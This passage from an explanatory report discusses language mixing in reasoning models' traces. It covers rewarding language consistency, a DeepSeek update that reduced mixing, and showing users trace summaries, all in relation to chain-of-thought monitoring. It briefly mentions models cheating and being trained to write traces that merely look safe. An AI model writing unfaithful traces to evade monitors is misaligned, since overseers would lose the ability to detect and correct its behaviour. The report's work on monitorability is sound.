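Developers can also reward language consistency during training. In the experiments described earlier, this reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to several points. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for the style or content of its trace could also make the trace less faithful. A language reward is probably one of the safer kinds, because keeping to one language doesn't make it harder for a trace to show that the model is cheating.

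DeepSeek has continued to reduce mixing since R1. According to its *Change Log*, the V3.1-Terminus update of 22 September 2025 reduced "Chinese-English mixing and occasional abnormal characters" after users complained. It is unclear from the entry whether the mixing was in the traces or the final answers, or how DeepSeek reduced it. There is no mention of mixing in later entries, up to 13 November 2026, possibly because the problem had gone or because it no longer seemed worth reporting.

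The update did not obviously reduce accuracy. DeepSeek published scores on six benchmarks for the model in reasoning mode without tools, and four changed by less than a point. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 15.9 to 21.7, while the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell from 2,091 to 2,046. DeepSeek also changed other things in the same update, so these scores can't isolate the effect of reducing mixing.

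Finally, developers can show users a summary of the trace in their own language. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their study because outside developers could get only summaries of those models' reasoning. A summary is easy to read, but users can't check it against the original, and they may never learn that the model switched languages. The developer can still run monitors on the full trace. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to publish full traces. Publication would let users report problems, but it could also push developers to train models to write traces that merely look safe. They do recommend that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' traces and consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, makes a similar recommendation in its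 *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).
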